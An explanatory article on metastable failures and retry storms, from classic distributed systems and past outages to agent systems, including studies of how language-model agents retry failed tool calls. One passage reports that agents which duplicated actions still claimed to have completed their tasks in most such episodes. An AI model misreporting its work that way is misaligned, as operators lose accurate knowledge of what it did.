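# Metastable failures and retry storms in systems of AI agents

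## How a brief disturbance can leave a system overloaded

A metastable failure is a degraded state of a computer system that persists after the disturbance that started it has ended, because the system's own behaviour sustains it. The most familiar kind is the retry storm, in which programs that get no answer in time resend their requests, and the repeated requests keep the system too busy to answer. Engineers of large distributed systems, in which many computers provide one service, have studied such failures under this name since 2021. In November 2026 several research groups published experiments in which the servers that run language models for AI agents got stuck in a similar way. Most of what engineers know about the mechanism still comes from older and simpler systems.

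### A retry storm in numbers

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) give a small example in the slides for *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, a survey that found 21 such failures in public incident reports. A server has a capacity of 1,000 requests a second, and its users send a load of 700 a second. Then another program on the same machine starts competing for the processor, and capacity drops to 600.

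Requests now arrive 100 a second faster than the server completes them, and the surplus waits in a queue. The programs that send requests, called clients, each have a timeout, a limit on how long they wait before treating a request as failed. After a timeout, a client usually retries by sending the same request again. Suppose the timeout is five seconds. After 30 seconds of interference, the queue holds 3,000 requests, a new request has to wait five seconds for its turn, and clients begin to time out. If every client then retries once, the server receives 1,400 requests a second, of which only 700 are new.

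| Phase | Capacity (requests a second) | Load received | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 1,000 | 700 | 300 to spare |
| Interference begins | 600 | 700 | 100 short |
| Retries begin | 600 | 1,400 | 800 short |
| Interference ends | 1,000 | 1,400 | 400 short |

By the last row, the interference has gone and the server is back to its original speed, but it is falling behind by 400 requests a second, compared with 100 when the trouble started. The interference was the trigger, the temporary disturbance that starts the failure. The retries are the sustaining effect, the feedback loop that keeps the system degraded after the trigger has gone. A long queue causes timeouts, timeouts cause retries, and retries lengthen the queue. The amplification factor is the load a system receives divided by the load its users originally asked for, and here it is two.

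A server can complete 1,000 requests a second and still fail to satisfy 700 users a second. In *Metastability and Distributed Systems*, Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, describes how this happens. The server works through its queue and reaches each request only after the client has stopped waiting, so it does the work and sends an answer that nobody receives. Its throughput, the rate at which it completes work of any kind, looks excellent, but its goodput, the rate at which it completes useful work, is zero. An operator who watches only the throughput graph might well conclude that the server is keeping up.

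The example simplifies a good deal by assuming that every client retries exactly once and that the server never discards a request whose client has left. Requests in real systems also need different amounts of work, so Huang and colleagues define load and capacity in abstract units of work per second. A system that can do 100 units a second can handle 100 one-unit requests or 50 two-unit requests in that time. This matters for language models, where one call may need many times the computation of another.

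### Three states

The server in the example was at risk of this failure before anything went wrong. Each request is retried at most once, so retries can at most double the load. If the users had sent fewer than 500 requests a second, the doubled load would have stayed within the restored capacity of 1,000, the queue would have drained, and the retries would have stopped. Below 500 requests a second, the system is in the stable state and recovers by itself once a trigger has passed. At 700 it is in the vulnerable state. It runs normally, and may do so for years, but a large enough trigger can push it into the third state, which is the metastable failure itself.

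To recover, the system also needs the load to fall below 500 requests a second. Returning to the original 700 does not end the retry storm, because the clients double that load to 1,400. Two servers with the same hardware, software and users can therefore behave quite differently in the afternoon because one of them had a brief disturbance that morning.

A system can be more or less vulnerable, so Huang and colleagues consider the size of the trigger, its duration and the spare capacity together. If interference had reduced the example server's capacity by 250 requests a second, the remaining 750 would have been enough for its load of 700, and no queue would have formed. Losing the full 400 for only twenty seconds would have built a queue of 2,000 requests, but no client would have timed out, and the restored server would have cleared the queue in about seven seconds. When the same interference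 lasts a minute, retries have time to begin and the overload persists. Retries start only after the first timeouts, so for a short period removing the trigger is still enough for the server to recover.

A sudden surge of users can also be a trigger. It does the same harm as a loss of capacity, since both push load above capacity for a while. Sustaining effects can also act on either load or capacity. Retries raise load, while other feedback loops keep capacity low.

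### Overload that ends, overload that spreads

A ticket shop slows down when a popular concert goes on sale and recovers when the rush is over, perhaps after a few minutes spent clearing the backlog. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) distinguishes this kind of traditional overload, in which throughput recovers once the external shock disappears, from a metastable failure, in which it does not.

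A single system can do either. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, simulated a server that handles 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30, with clients that retry every four steps until they get an answer. After a modest surge, the backlog cleared and service returned to normal. After a larger one the backlog grew without limit, although new requests had gone back to 30 per step. Nothing about the server or its clients differed between the two runs, so a system that has survived one surge has shown only that it can survive a surge of that size. (Farahbakhsh and colleagues also count self-sustaining bad states that involve no overload at all, such as a number of active servers that keeps swinging up and down.)

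People often call such incidents cascading failures, a phrase Huang and colleagues list among the older names for them. Strictly, a cascade is a failure that spreads, as when one server goes down, its traffic moves to other servers, and they go down too. A metastable failure is one that continues after its original cause is gone, whether or not it spreads. A retry storm can stay inside one server for hours, while a cascade that takes down a whole data centre can end soon after someone repairs the first fault. Some of the outages that Huang and colleagues examined were both, because the spread of overload from machine to machine kept the system down.

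### Why operators run systems in the vulnerable state

Operators leave the safe, stable state because staying in it costs more. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a database that can handle 300 requests a second. The operator puts a cache, a fast store of recent answers, in front of it. If the cache can answer 90% of requests, only one in ten reaches the database, so the same database can support 3,000 requests a second.

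The cache lets the operator serve ten times as many requests, but it also takes the system out of the stable state. If the cache fails or restarts empty, 3,000 requests a second reach a database that can serve 300. The overload can also prevent recovery. In a common arrangement, the cache refills from the database's answers, but requests to an overloaded database time out, so the cache stays empty. The system remains stuck even if no client retries, because its capacity stays low.

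To be safe if the cache is lost, the operator would have to limit traffic to 300 requests a second or pay for ten times as much database capacity. Either choice would give up the benefit of the cache, and few organisations would do that to guard against an event they may never have seen. Instead, they have to decide how much vulnerability to accept. Huang and colleagues call this decision a best guess, because nobody can easily predict how a large system will behave if load rises or messages take more work to process.

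Brooker points out that adding retries lowers the day-to-day error rate, since many small faults disappear on a second attempt. A team that reviews its error rate every week will therefore see retries as an improvement and may keep adding them, even though each addition makes a small outage more likely to grow into a retry storm.

### An old behaviour under a new name

The current vocabulary comes from *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021), a workshop paper that drew on years of operating such systems at scale. It brought failures that had looked unrelated into one framework. Bronson and colleagues treat the sustaining loop as the root cause of an outage, whereas engineers investigating one tend to look for the event that triggered it. They reason that many different triggers can lead to the same stuck state, so removing one still leaves the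 others. They described a systematic way to build systems that withstand unknown metastable failures as an open problem.

Brooker recommended the paper but objected that it overstates its novelty. People in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew about this kind of behaviour, and Brooker had given a talk on part of the problem in 2019 under the name bistability, which means having two stable states. The objection seems fair, and Huang and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the 2021 paper, wrote a year later that the phenomenon "is not new". The 2021 paper supplied a common description for incidents that practitioners had been calling persistent congestion, death spirals or retry storms, depending on where they met them. If Brooker is right, people who build software can use the mathematics of control systems.

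The closest forerunner is a failure in computer networks that Nagle (1984) named congestion collapse in *Congestion Control in IP/TCP Internetworks*. It begins when a sudden load on a busy network, such as the start of a large file transfer, delays packets of data for longer than the senders wait before resending them. The senders then add second and third copies to a network that is still carrying the first. Soon each packet crosses the network several times, and useful traffic falls to a small fraction of normal. Nagle wrote, "This condition is stable." Nagle and colleagues at Ford Aerospace had deliberately pushed their own network into this condition and watched it stay there. They also warned that adding memory to the network's switching machines would not help, because longer queues would postpone the collapse and then make it worse, with a larger share of duplicates.

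In October 1986, the public Internet suffered its own congestion collapse, which is essentially a retry storm with packets instead of requests. *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988) reports that the data rate between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Jacobson traced much of the trouble to poor retransmission timers in the senders. The remedy was to make senders estimate reply times better, wait progressively longer between attempts, and start more slowly.

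### Agents as a source of load

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, calls tools and reads the results until a task is done. A tool is another program that the model can use, such as a web search, a database or a terminal. One agent's run at one task is a session. An agent fixing a bug might open a file, change a line and run the tests, and each step needs a call to the server that runs the model and a call to a tool. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (Huang and Liu, 2026) reports a median of 42 model calls per session in public records of coding agents. One task can therefore set off dozens of requests, any of which can time out.

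When a step fails, the software around an agent's model may retry it, as any other client might. Unlike older clients, the model may also replan, which means reading the error message and choosing a new course of action. If a search fails, for example, it might try a second search engine, or download the documents and look through them itself. Both retrying and replanning can add load to a system already under strain. A server can in principle recognise a retry because it repeats the same request, but a call from a new plan looks like new demand.

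The danger depends partly on how the load responds to delay. Open-loop load arrives whether or not the system has answered earlier requests, as when thousands of people independently visit a website. With closed-loop load, each client waits for an answer before sending its next request. A fixed group of closed-loop clients therefore sends requests less often when the server slows down, which limits the load.

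An agent session is closed-loop because the model must read the result of one step before it can choose the next. But people and other programs keep starting new sessions even when existing ones are running slowly, and *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting load as partly open. Slow service can therefore increase the number of sessions the server has to handle, even though each session waits for its results. If three sessions start every minute and each lasts ten minutes, about thirty are running at any time. If slow service stretches them to thirty minutes, about ninety are running.

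Timeouts further weaken the limit that waiting for answers places on a client's load. Zhang and Wang (2026) note in *Cancellation Is Not Enough* that a model server may keep computing an answer after the client has disconnected. A client that gives up and retries can have two copies of the same request on the server while waiting for only one.

Model servers also use a cache similar to the one in front of the database. Each model call in a session sends the whole conversation so far, and in the agent sessions that Lu and colleagues studied, about 98% of that text was already in the preceding call. Servers avoid most of the repeated work by keeping a prefix cache, which stores the computation for text they have already processed and lets them reuse it when a later call begins with the same text. An operator who relies on that reuse to handle the traffic runs the same risk as the owner of the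 300-request database, because the servers would be overloaded without the cache.

Systems of AI agents thus have all the ingredients of a metastable failure, and there is some evidence that many agents sharing models and tools could sustain an overload as the clients of older systems do. Zhang and Wang observe that if calls arrive at 0.6 times a server's capacity and each is attempted four times, the load reaches 2.4 times capacity. This is the same calculation as in the worked example, with more retries. In all three 2026 studies, model servers stayed degraded after a burst of extra work had ended. However, those experiments used synthetic or recorded workloads in which no model could change its plan and no tool could become overloaded. The claim that replanning and shared tools can also sustain an overload is still an inference from older systems.

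## What recorded outages show

Companies that run large online services often publish an incident report after a serious outage. Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of these reports for metastable failures. They started with the incident pages of large cloud providers, then added reports from smaller organisations, found in engineers' collections and weekly outage digests. In each report they looked for a temporary trigger, extra work the system created in response, and remedies that metastable failures often need. The main one is load shedding, in which operators refuse or drop some work so that the system can complete the rest.

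Huang and colleagues found 21 cases in hundreds of reports, including four each at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. They also studied a case from inside Twitter, where a program's automatic memory clean-up kept a service slow, bringing the total to 22 failures at 11 organisations. Metastable failures were rare in the reports, but they make up a larger share of the worst outages. Huang and colleagues attribute at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages in a decade to them. AWS publishes a summary after every outage with broad and significant effects on customers, and it lists 15 between April 2011 and December 2021.

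About 45% of the triggers were engineers' errors, such as a faulty configuration change, or latent bugs. Load surges played a part in about 35% of the incidents, and 45% of the incidents had more than one trigger.

Retries were the most common sustaining effect, appearing in 12 of the 21 incidents in the survey's table. In other cases the system spent its capacity handling errors, or its programs delayed each other while competing for the same data. Operators shed load in more than 55% of the cases. Some restarted servers to empty their queues, and some changed a policy, for example by turning off a feature that kept servers from rejoining the system.

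Outages most often lasted 4 to 10 hours. The longest, at IBM, lasted more than 73 hours, and the shortest in the table ended after about ten minutes. Operators rarely have to explain such short failures in public, so the typical metastable failure is probably shorter and milder than the survey suggests.

Huang and colleagues treated load shedding as a sign of a metastable failure when choosing cases, so they were more likely to find cases that ended with it. Many reports were vague, and the authors had to use their judgement. Their table shades the incidents for which a sustaining effect is plausible but the description leaves it unclear. With only 21 incidents, reclassifying one changes any of these percentages by about five points. The survey is good evidence that metastable failures happen in many kinds of system and that retries often sustain them, but it does not show how likely a particular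 system is to fail this way.

### Reading an incident report

The survey's table includes an outage of DynamoDB, an AWS database service, on 20 September 2015. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts*, DynamoDB divides each customer's tables into partitions and spreads them over many servers. Huang and colleagues list two triggers, a surge in load and a network disruption. Both can pass quickly, but the outage lasted more than four and a half hours.

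The sustaining effect explains the difference. Servers retried failed requests and, one after another, lost their normal role in the system ("cascading server demotion" in the table). To end the outage, engineers added capacity and paused operations on metadata, the system's records about its own data. The pause strongly suggests that repairing the network was not enough, since engineers would otherwise have had no reason to hold back legitimate work as well.

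A reader can analyze a new outage report the same way, by comparing when the trigger ended with when service recovered. If the two times are close, the outage was probably ordinary overload. If they are far apart, the reader can look for work that the system created because it was failing, and check whether the outage ended when engineers stopped that work or added or freed capacity for it.

A long delay before recovery does not prove that a feedback loop sustained the outage, because a large backlog can take hours to clear even while the system steadily reduces it. A mention of retries in an outage report does not prove it either, since clients may stop retrying as soon as the original fault is gone.

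### One outage with and without a loop

A later DynamoDB outage shows why it helps to apply this test to each part of an incident separately. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), the outage began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025, when two copies of an automatic program interfered with each other and erased the database's network address in one region. Engineers restored the address by 2:25 a.m., and customers could connect again by 2:40. This part was not a metastable failure, because the database recovered within minutes of the repair.

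EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, did not recover when DynamoDB did. A program inside EC2 manages the physical machines and must keep renewing a temporary record, called a lease, for each one. EC2 cannot start new virtual servers on a machine without a lease. Renewal depends on DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring for more than two and a half hours. When DynamoDB came back, the program tried to restore the missing leases across the region, but there were so many that attempts timed out before they could finish, and the program queued more.

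AWS describes the result as "congestive collapse". Its engineers had no established procedure for it and tried several remedies. At 4:14 a.m. they began limiting incoming work and restarting the hosts that ran the program, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 a.m. every machine had a lease again. By AWS's account, then, the loop outlasted its trigger by about three hours. The repeated work came from inside EC2, so the loop did not depend on customer retries.

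The system that sends network settings to new virtual servers then had a large backlog and did not return to normal speed until 10:36 a.m. AWS reports delayed work there but no loop.

The late settings also caused AWS's load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, to alternately fail and pass their health checks. The extra work slowed the checking system, and an automatic response then took healthy capacity out of service. Engineers stopped the removals at 9:36 a.m. by turning off that response. This looks like a feedback loop, but settings were still arriving late at the time, so nobody can tell whether the loop would have continued without the delays.

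### Outages at AI companies

*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) names two recent examples of metastable failure, an AWS outage in July 2024 and an OpenAI outage in December 2024. The paper analyses neither, and OpenAI's own account of its outage only partly supports calling it metastable.

OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) describes an outage on 11 December triggered by a new monitoring program. The program made every machine in OpenAI's clusters send resource-intensive requests to the software that administers the cluster. The requests overloaded that software, and services could no longer look up one another's addresses. Engineers identified the cause within minutes, but they needed the administrative software to remove the program, and the overload had locked them out. They shrank the clusters, blocked access to the administrative interface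 and added servers to it until they could get in. Recovery then began immediately.

The trigger was therefore still present for most of the outage. The overload helped keep its own cause in place, which is a kind of feedback loop, but a metastable failure is one that continues after its trigger is gone. The end of the incident was closer to that. Some clusters stayed degraded because many services tried to download what they needed at the same time, and engineers had to intervene again. OpenAI does not say whether failed downloads led to more downloads, so this may have been a feedback loop or only a burst of simultaneous requests.

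Supermemory, a smaller company that stores information for AI applications, provides a clearer case. On 18 October 2025, its database began rejecting queries. Supermemory's *Incident Report* (2025) describes how failed queries set off automatic retries, which added load and made more queries fail. Even after the company moved to more powerful hardware, this retry storm kept the database's processors busy for about 15 minutes.

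In several other outages, load was heavy or retries added to it, but the operators' accounts do not establish that a feedback loop continued after the trigger ended. GitHub described one such outage in its search service (2025) and another that occurred on 26 August 2026 (2026). OpenAI has published accounts of outages on 10 February, 12 February, 2 June and 19 July 2026.

| Outage | What started it | What happened next | How it ended |
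|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub search, August 2025 | Unreliable connections to search servers | Queued retries overwhelmed the load balancers | Engineers slowed search indexing; a search server later rebooted |
| OpenAI, 10 February 2026 | Demand above the capacity of one group of model servers | Requests failed for about 105 minutes | Engineers shed load, turned off some retries and added servers |
| OpenAI, 12 February 2026 | A software update made clusters reject requests | Retries raised traffic for a time | Service recovered by itself within 20 minutes |
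| OpenAI, 2 June 2026 | A new configuration made a service open connections repeatedly | A failing rate limiter wrongly refused requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Engineers disabled the configuration and redirected traffic |
| OpenAI, 19 July 2026 | Maintenance removed a copy of a database | Caches worked less well, which raised load elsewhere | Engineers redirected traffic to other regions |
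| GitHub Actions, 26 August 2026 | A burst of events arrived at the daily peak | The database saturated and jobs waited in queues | Engineers limited incoming work, then raised the limit in steps |

The 12 February outage is a counterexample, because retries increased traffic but the service still recovered on its own once the update was complete. On 10 February and 19 July, capacity was still short when engineers intervened, so the original shortage is enough to explain the overload.

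The 26 August case is harder to judge. GitHub writes that the burst pushed the database "past its tipping point". Switching to another copy of the database helped only briefly, and engineers had to restore traffic slowly to avoid overwhelming it again. These details fit a metastable failure, but GitHub identifies no sustaining effect and says its infrastructure had not kept up with ordinary growth. Huang and colleagues would probably have shaded this row.

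An automatic reaction can also prolong an outage without forming a loop. On 23 July 2026, OpenAI had begun to recover from a network fault at its infrastructure provider when the provider's automatic protection against malicious traffic caused a second wave of disruption. Services recovered about three hours later.

Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, reported that the many outages at banks, airlines and Microsoft services in November 2026 were probably unconnected. AI contributed to some of them, but officials did not attribute them to agent traffic. Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, relays testimony to Congress that organisations had overwhelmed their systems with hurried security updates because AI models were finding so many weaknesses. This testimony identifies a trigger for the outages but no effect that sustained them.

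### GitHub and the traffic of agents

The outage closest to a retry storm among agents happened at GitHub on 17 August 2026. Traffic reached a new peak, and a component in one data centre failed to scale with it. The overload spread to four load-balancing machines, and users across GitHub could no longer log in reliably. According to the newsletter Main Branch, engineers paused the load-balancing software on those machines at 16:36 UTC, and most services recovered immediately.

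Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, took longer. Before a user's editor can use Copilot, it must obtain a token that proves the user has access. When the service that issues tokens became slow to reply, it exposed a bug in the widely used editor Visual Studio Code, and one failed request could lead to many more. Surfing Complexity's *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series* (2026) quotes GitHub's figures for traffic to the token service, which rose from a normal 7,000 to 9,000 requests a second to between 70,000 and 100,000 during the outage.

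That is an amplification factor of about ten. By the same calculation as for the 700-request server, a service whose clients all react this way is in the stable state only while its users' original requests need less than a tenth of its capacity.

GitHub could not repair every installed copy of the editor during the outage, so its engineers refused token requests at the load balancer and then let them back in gradually. The token service did not fully recover until 21:02, almost four and a half hours after most of GitHub. Vlad Fedorov, GitHub's chief technology officer, writes in *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026) that the company had to deal with the retry loop before it could safely restore traffic, which is good evidence that the loop outlasted its trigger.

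GitHub had experienced a similar loop on 6 August in Actions, its service for running automated jobs. A routine software update briefly reduced capacity and overloaded the system. Engineers added capacity and limited incoming work, but as the main services recovered, the machines that run the jobs received some jobs that GitHub had already cancelled. They kept retrying these instead of taking valid work, creating what GitHub calls a "self-amplifying backlog". The backlog cleared after engineers changed the software so that the machines stopped requesting invalid jobs. The incident lasted 10 hours and 42 minutes.

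Both of GitHub's loops depended on a bug, so GitHub can remove them by fixing the code. Isaacs and colleagues study a more difficult kind of failure, which can occur without an explicit error in the code. The lease failure at AWS seems to be of this kind, since the program was repeating necessary work and had too much of it to do.

Agents may well have helped bring GitHub close to its limits. The number of commits, or saved sets of code changes, rose from 1.4 billion a month in April 2026 to 2.9 billion in August. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* attributes the strain to AI and reports that GitHub's total load grew about 3.5 times over two years. Neither figure separates agents from people or older automatic tools, so the agents' share of the August peak is unknown.

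Agents also depended on the services that failed. On 20 August, GitHub's cloud agent, which carries out programming tasks on the company's own servers, showed out-of-date results for hours after a database region failed. Updates piled up until engineers moved the work to another region and the backlog cleared, but the tasks ran to completion. GitHub describes no retry loop in this incident. In the two August incidents that did have one, the repeated requests came from fixed program code in an editor and in job-running machines, not from a model that replanned.

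## Where an agent system repeats failed work

Several layers of an agent system can repeat a failed step. Most are fixed programs, like the editor and the job-running machines in GitHub's August incidents, but the model and the user can also repeat work. A layer usually cannot detect retries by the layers beneath it, so the attempts multiply. Working out how far a system can amplify a failure therefore requires a complete list of its layers.

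### Listing the layers

An engineer can most easily list the layers that repeat failed calls by taking one kind of call at a time, starting at the service that might fail and working outward. For each layer, the list should include which errors cause it to repeat a call, how many times it does so, and whether the repeated call goes to the same service. Model calls and tool calls need separate lists because different programs repeat them.

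The client library, the ready-made code that a program uses to send requests, is the layer closest to the service. OpenAI's Python library retries after connection errors, server errors and rate-limit errors, which occur when a client has sent too many requests in a given time. It does not retry once the program has begun to read a reply as a stream, because the program could then receive the same text twice, so it leaves interrupted replies to the next layer. Tools often have their own client libraries. AWS's *Retries* describes a library in which every client retries temporary failures automatically, and Pinecone's *Retries and Resilience* describes similar behaviour for a database that finds texts by their meaning.

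Agents may reach several model providers through a gateway. When a request fails, gateways such as LiteLLM send it to another provider (Pandey and Singh, 2026, *ContinuityBench*). This adds no load to the first provider, but the second receives the diverted traffic all at once.

The agent framework, the software that runs the loop of model calls and tool calls, can also repeat failed work. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) describe several frameworks' built-in ways of handling a failed tool, and found no controlled evaluation of any of them. Some frameworks retry the tool. OpenAI's Agents SDK turns the failure into a message and lets the model decide what to do next. A framework may also retry model calls, as described in LangChain's older documentation page *Dealing with API Errors*.

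The model can make the same call again, or make a new plan that reaches the same service by another route. If the whole session fails, a supervising program may restart it. A restart can take far more work than a retry because the new session also repeats every step that had succeeded, unless the program saved the agent's progress. A user who gets no answer may also give the agent the task again.

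| Layer | Example | Documented behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Client library for a model | OpenAI's Python library | 2 retries, so 3 attempts; each may last 10 minutes |
| Client library for a tool | Pinecone's library | 3 retries, so 4 attempts |
| Gateway | LiteLLM | Retries that the operator sets, then another provider |
| Agent framework, tool calls | Google's Agent Development Kit, with its retry plugin | Up to 3 retries |
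| Agent framework, model calls | LangChain's JavaScript library, older documentation | Up to 6 retries |
| Model | Any | No fixed number |
| Supervising program | A job queue | Whatever the operator sets |
| User | Any | No limit |

These numbers change between versions, and a framework can override the settings of the library it uses. An engineer can check the list by pointing one agent at a dummy service that always fails and counting the requests that arrive.

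### How the attempts multiply

Suppose that each attempt fails with probability p and that a layer makes at most n attempts. The first attempt always happens, the second happens only if the first failed, and the third only if both failed. The average number of attempts is therefore

1 + p + p² + … + pⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − pⁿ) / (1 − p).

When everything fails, p is 1 and the sum is simply n.

Suppose a model tries two plans for one step, and both call the same service. If the framework can make three attempts per plan, and the client library can send three requests per attempt, the step can produce up to 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 requests.

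| Share of attempts that fail | Average requests, client library only (at most 3) | Average requests, all three layers (at most 18) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.75 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 2.71 | 8.50 |
| 100% | 3 | 18 |

At a failure rate of 1%, the two outer layers add about one request per million steps, too few to show on a traffic graph. The two systems differ noticeably only when most attempts fail. By the calculation used for GitHub's token service, a service behind all three layers is in the stable state only while its users' original requests need less than an eighteenth (about 5.6%) of its capacity. With the client library alone, the limit is a third.

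Eighteen attempts is the maximum, and a system may make far fewer, because a layer adds none if it does not retry after that error. If every attempt runs into a ten-minute timeout, eighteen in a row take three hours, whereas a server that refuses requests immediately may receive all eighteen within minutes. The formula also assumes that p stays constant and that attempts fail independently. Neither assumption holds in an overload, because p rises with the load.

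Combinations of retry layers are easy to find in real systems. Google's plugin can lead an agent to run a failed tool four times. If the tool queries a Pinecone database, each run can send four requests, for a total of 16. The actual number should be lower, because Pinecone's library holds back retries while a server is failing steadily. Pandey and Singh's test program made up to five attempts on top of the retries in Anthropic's client library, and they set a timeout of 300 seconds to leave room for the library's waits. Even a single setting can multiply attempts. If a framework passes "three attempts" to both the client library and its own retry code, a request that keeps failing is sent nine times.

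### The cost of resending the conversation

If an agent system uses the model to choose what to do after a tool fails, each failure requires another model call, which resends the conversation. Suppose the conversation is C tokens long before the first failed attempt (tokens are the word fragments that models process), and each failed attempt adds d tokens for the call and its error message. If the tool fails k times, the k model calls that follow these failures contain a total of kC + dk(k + 1)/2 tokens.

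If a conversation is 40,000 tokens long and each of five failures adds 500 tokens, the five follow-up requests contain 207,500 tokens in total, of which only 2,500 are new. A working prefix cache lets the server avoid recomputing most of the rest. In Woo and colleagues' tests on real coding sessions, one way of adding a note after a failed call made the server recompute a median of only 1,081 tokens. But if the cache no longer holds the conversation, a failing tool can put a heavy load on a healthy model server.

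### What models do after a failure

How many retries a model adds depends heavily on how the failure is presented to it. Woo and colleagues gave six open models, with 7 to 35 billion parameters, a temporary tool error that they could have overcome by repeating the call. Five of the six repeated it in at most 37% of cases. When the researchers replaced the failed exchange with a note describing the error, the same five almost always repeated the call.

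In another of their tests, a coding agent had to fetch data from a service that always refused it access, so retrying was pointless. The agent averaged 7.7 requests with Qwen3-8B and 3.8 with the larger Qwen3-32B. When given a clear note that retrying could not help, it made one request. The test covered only six tasks and two fairly small models, but the two plans assumed above look too few for agents like these.

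A timeout is harder to judge than an explicit refusal, because the request may still be running or may have succeeded. Some services solve this with an idempotency key, a label the client attaches to a request so that the service carries it out at most once, however many copies arrive. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested whether models use such keys properly, collecting 1,728 decisions on four software tasks, such as creating an issue or a release after the first request had timed out.

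In one study, the prompt explained the rules and gave the valid key, but also displayed a second key that did not apply. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the second key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". In 11 of the other 30 decisions, Luna retried with the wrong key, which could have duplicated the work, and in 19 it left the matter unresolved. Three more phrasings of each kind gave a similar gap, 113 of 120 against 27 of 120. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra chose correctly all 40 times under every description.

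Luna's mistake is understandable, because "recovery key" is a misleading name for a key that does not work. The order of the options also had an effect, as GPT-5.6 Terra and the older GPT-5.4 chose to retry 17 to 27 percentage points less often when the prompt listed retrying first. Liu and colleagues tested one decision at a time, with the models' reasoning turned off, so their results do not show how many retries an agent would make during an outage. They do show that an engineer cannot infer a model's retry behaviour from a setting, and that changing the prompt may alter it.

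### Failed attempts left in the conversation

An agent that retries a task normally keeps its failed attempt in the conversation. Yang (2026) argues in *Why Retrying Fails* that the failed attempt contaminates later ones. In Yang's model, an agent completes a task with probability a on the first attempt and a lower probability b on each later one. Its chance of success within K attempts is a + (1 − a)[1 − (1 − b)ᴷ⁻¹].

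Yang fits the formula to a published result from Verdent, a coding agent that solved 76.1% of a benchmark's tasks on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. Three independent attempts would have solved 98.6%. The formula gives 81.2% if each attempt after the first succeeds only 11.3% of the time. At that rate, an agent limited to three attempts would make an average of 1.45 per task, rather than the 1.30 expected from independent attempts, so contamination would increase load as well as lower the quality of the work.

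This is weak evidence for contamination, though, because the formula had one unknown and only one number to match, so it was bound to fit. Tasks that an agent fails once are also harder than average, which would produce a similar gap without contamination. Yang's own comparison supports this explanation. USEagent, which began every attempt with a fresh conversation, solved 33.2% of its tasks on the first attempt and 49.5% within five. Independent attempts with the same success rate would have solved 86.7% within five.

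Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested the mechanism directly on six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. When the models chose among four possible calls, the probability of choosing the one that fails was 0.06 before the attempt and 0.54 once the conversation contained the call and its error message. The presence of the call's text accounted for 83% of the increase, so clearer error messages could do little to reduce it.

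Yang recommends clearing away the failed attempt before trying again. In Gumaan's tests, this produced more exact repeats than anything else tried, because a model that always picks its most probable answer gives the same answer to the same conversation. Replacing the failed call with a short description removed 76% of the effect. These figures can't be assumed to hold for the much larger models behind most agents. Most of the models in Woo and colleagues' study instead failed to repeat calls that were worth repeating.

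### Checking before retrying

After a timeout, an agent can check whether the work was done before retrying. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tested this check, built into the code around the tools, on two simulated office tasks. One was to activate a customer's account and send a single welcome message. At the highest fault rate, the check reduced the share of runs with a duplicated action from 72% to 20% on that task and from 76% to 20% on the other.

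The comparison exaggerates the benefit of checking, because the researchers had instructed the other agent to retry without checking. They also used only one model, with 25 runs for each setting. In a separate comparison, agents that checked but never retried completed about 80% of tasks, compared with 72% for agents that checked and then retried if necessary. With so few runs, the difference may be due to chance, but it suggests that the retries contributed little.

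In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models in 25,930 simulated episodes and found that checking whether work was done before retrying it often fails to prevent duplicates if the original request is still in progress. The strongest models duplicated the work in 0.5% of episodes when the service had finished and only its reply was lost. When the request was still in progress, they did so in 56%, because the check found nothing and they sent the request again. Liu and colleagues note that in Li's results the rate was 65% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 25% for the newer GPT-6 Astra.

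Better models can lower that rate, but checking alone cannot remove the problem. Li proves this by comparing a lost request with a late one. Until the late request finishes, the two look the same to an agent, so an agent that resends lost requests after a certain wait will also resend any late request that takes longer than that. The agent could tell them apart only if it knew the longest a request could take.

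Overload routinely creates this situation because requests sit in a queue while their clients time out. The checks also add requests to a service that is already busy. Although checking first protects well against charging a customer twice, it is therefore poor protection against a retry storm.

Li found that the share of episodes in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50% when the client's retries were hidden from the model. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicated action, the agent reported that it had completed the task. To know how much work the agents repeat, an operator therefore has to count requests at the service.

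### A hundred agents and fifteen requests a minute

Pandey and Singh encountered a burst of retries while testing how conversations survive a change of provider. They ran 100 conversations at once and deliberately made the main provider fail. Their gateway then sent all the traffic to Google's Gemini, on a free plan that allowed 15 requests a minute. Gemini accepted a few requests and refused the rest. The refused clients all waited two seconds and retried together, until the connection attempts exhausted the test machine's resources and the gateway crashed. Pandey and Singh call this cycle "self-sustaining".

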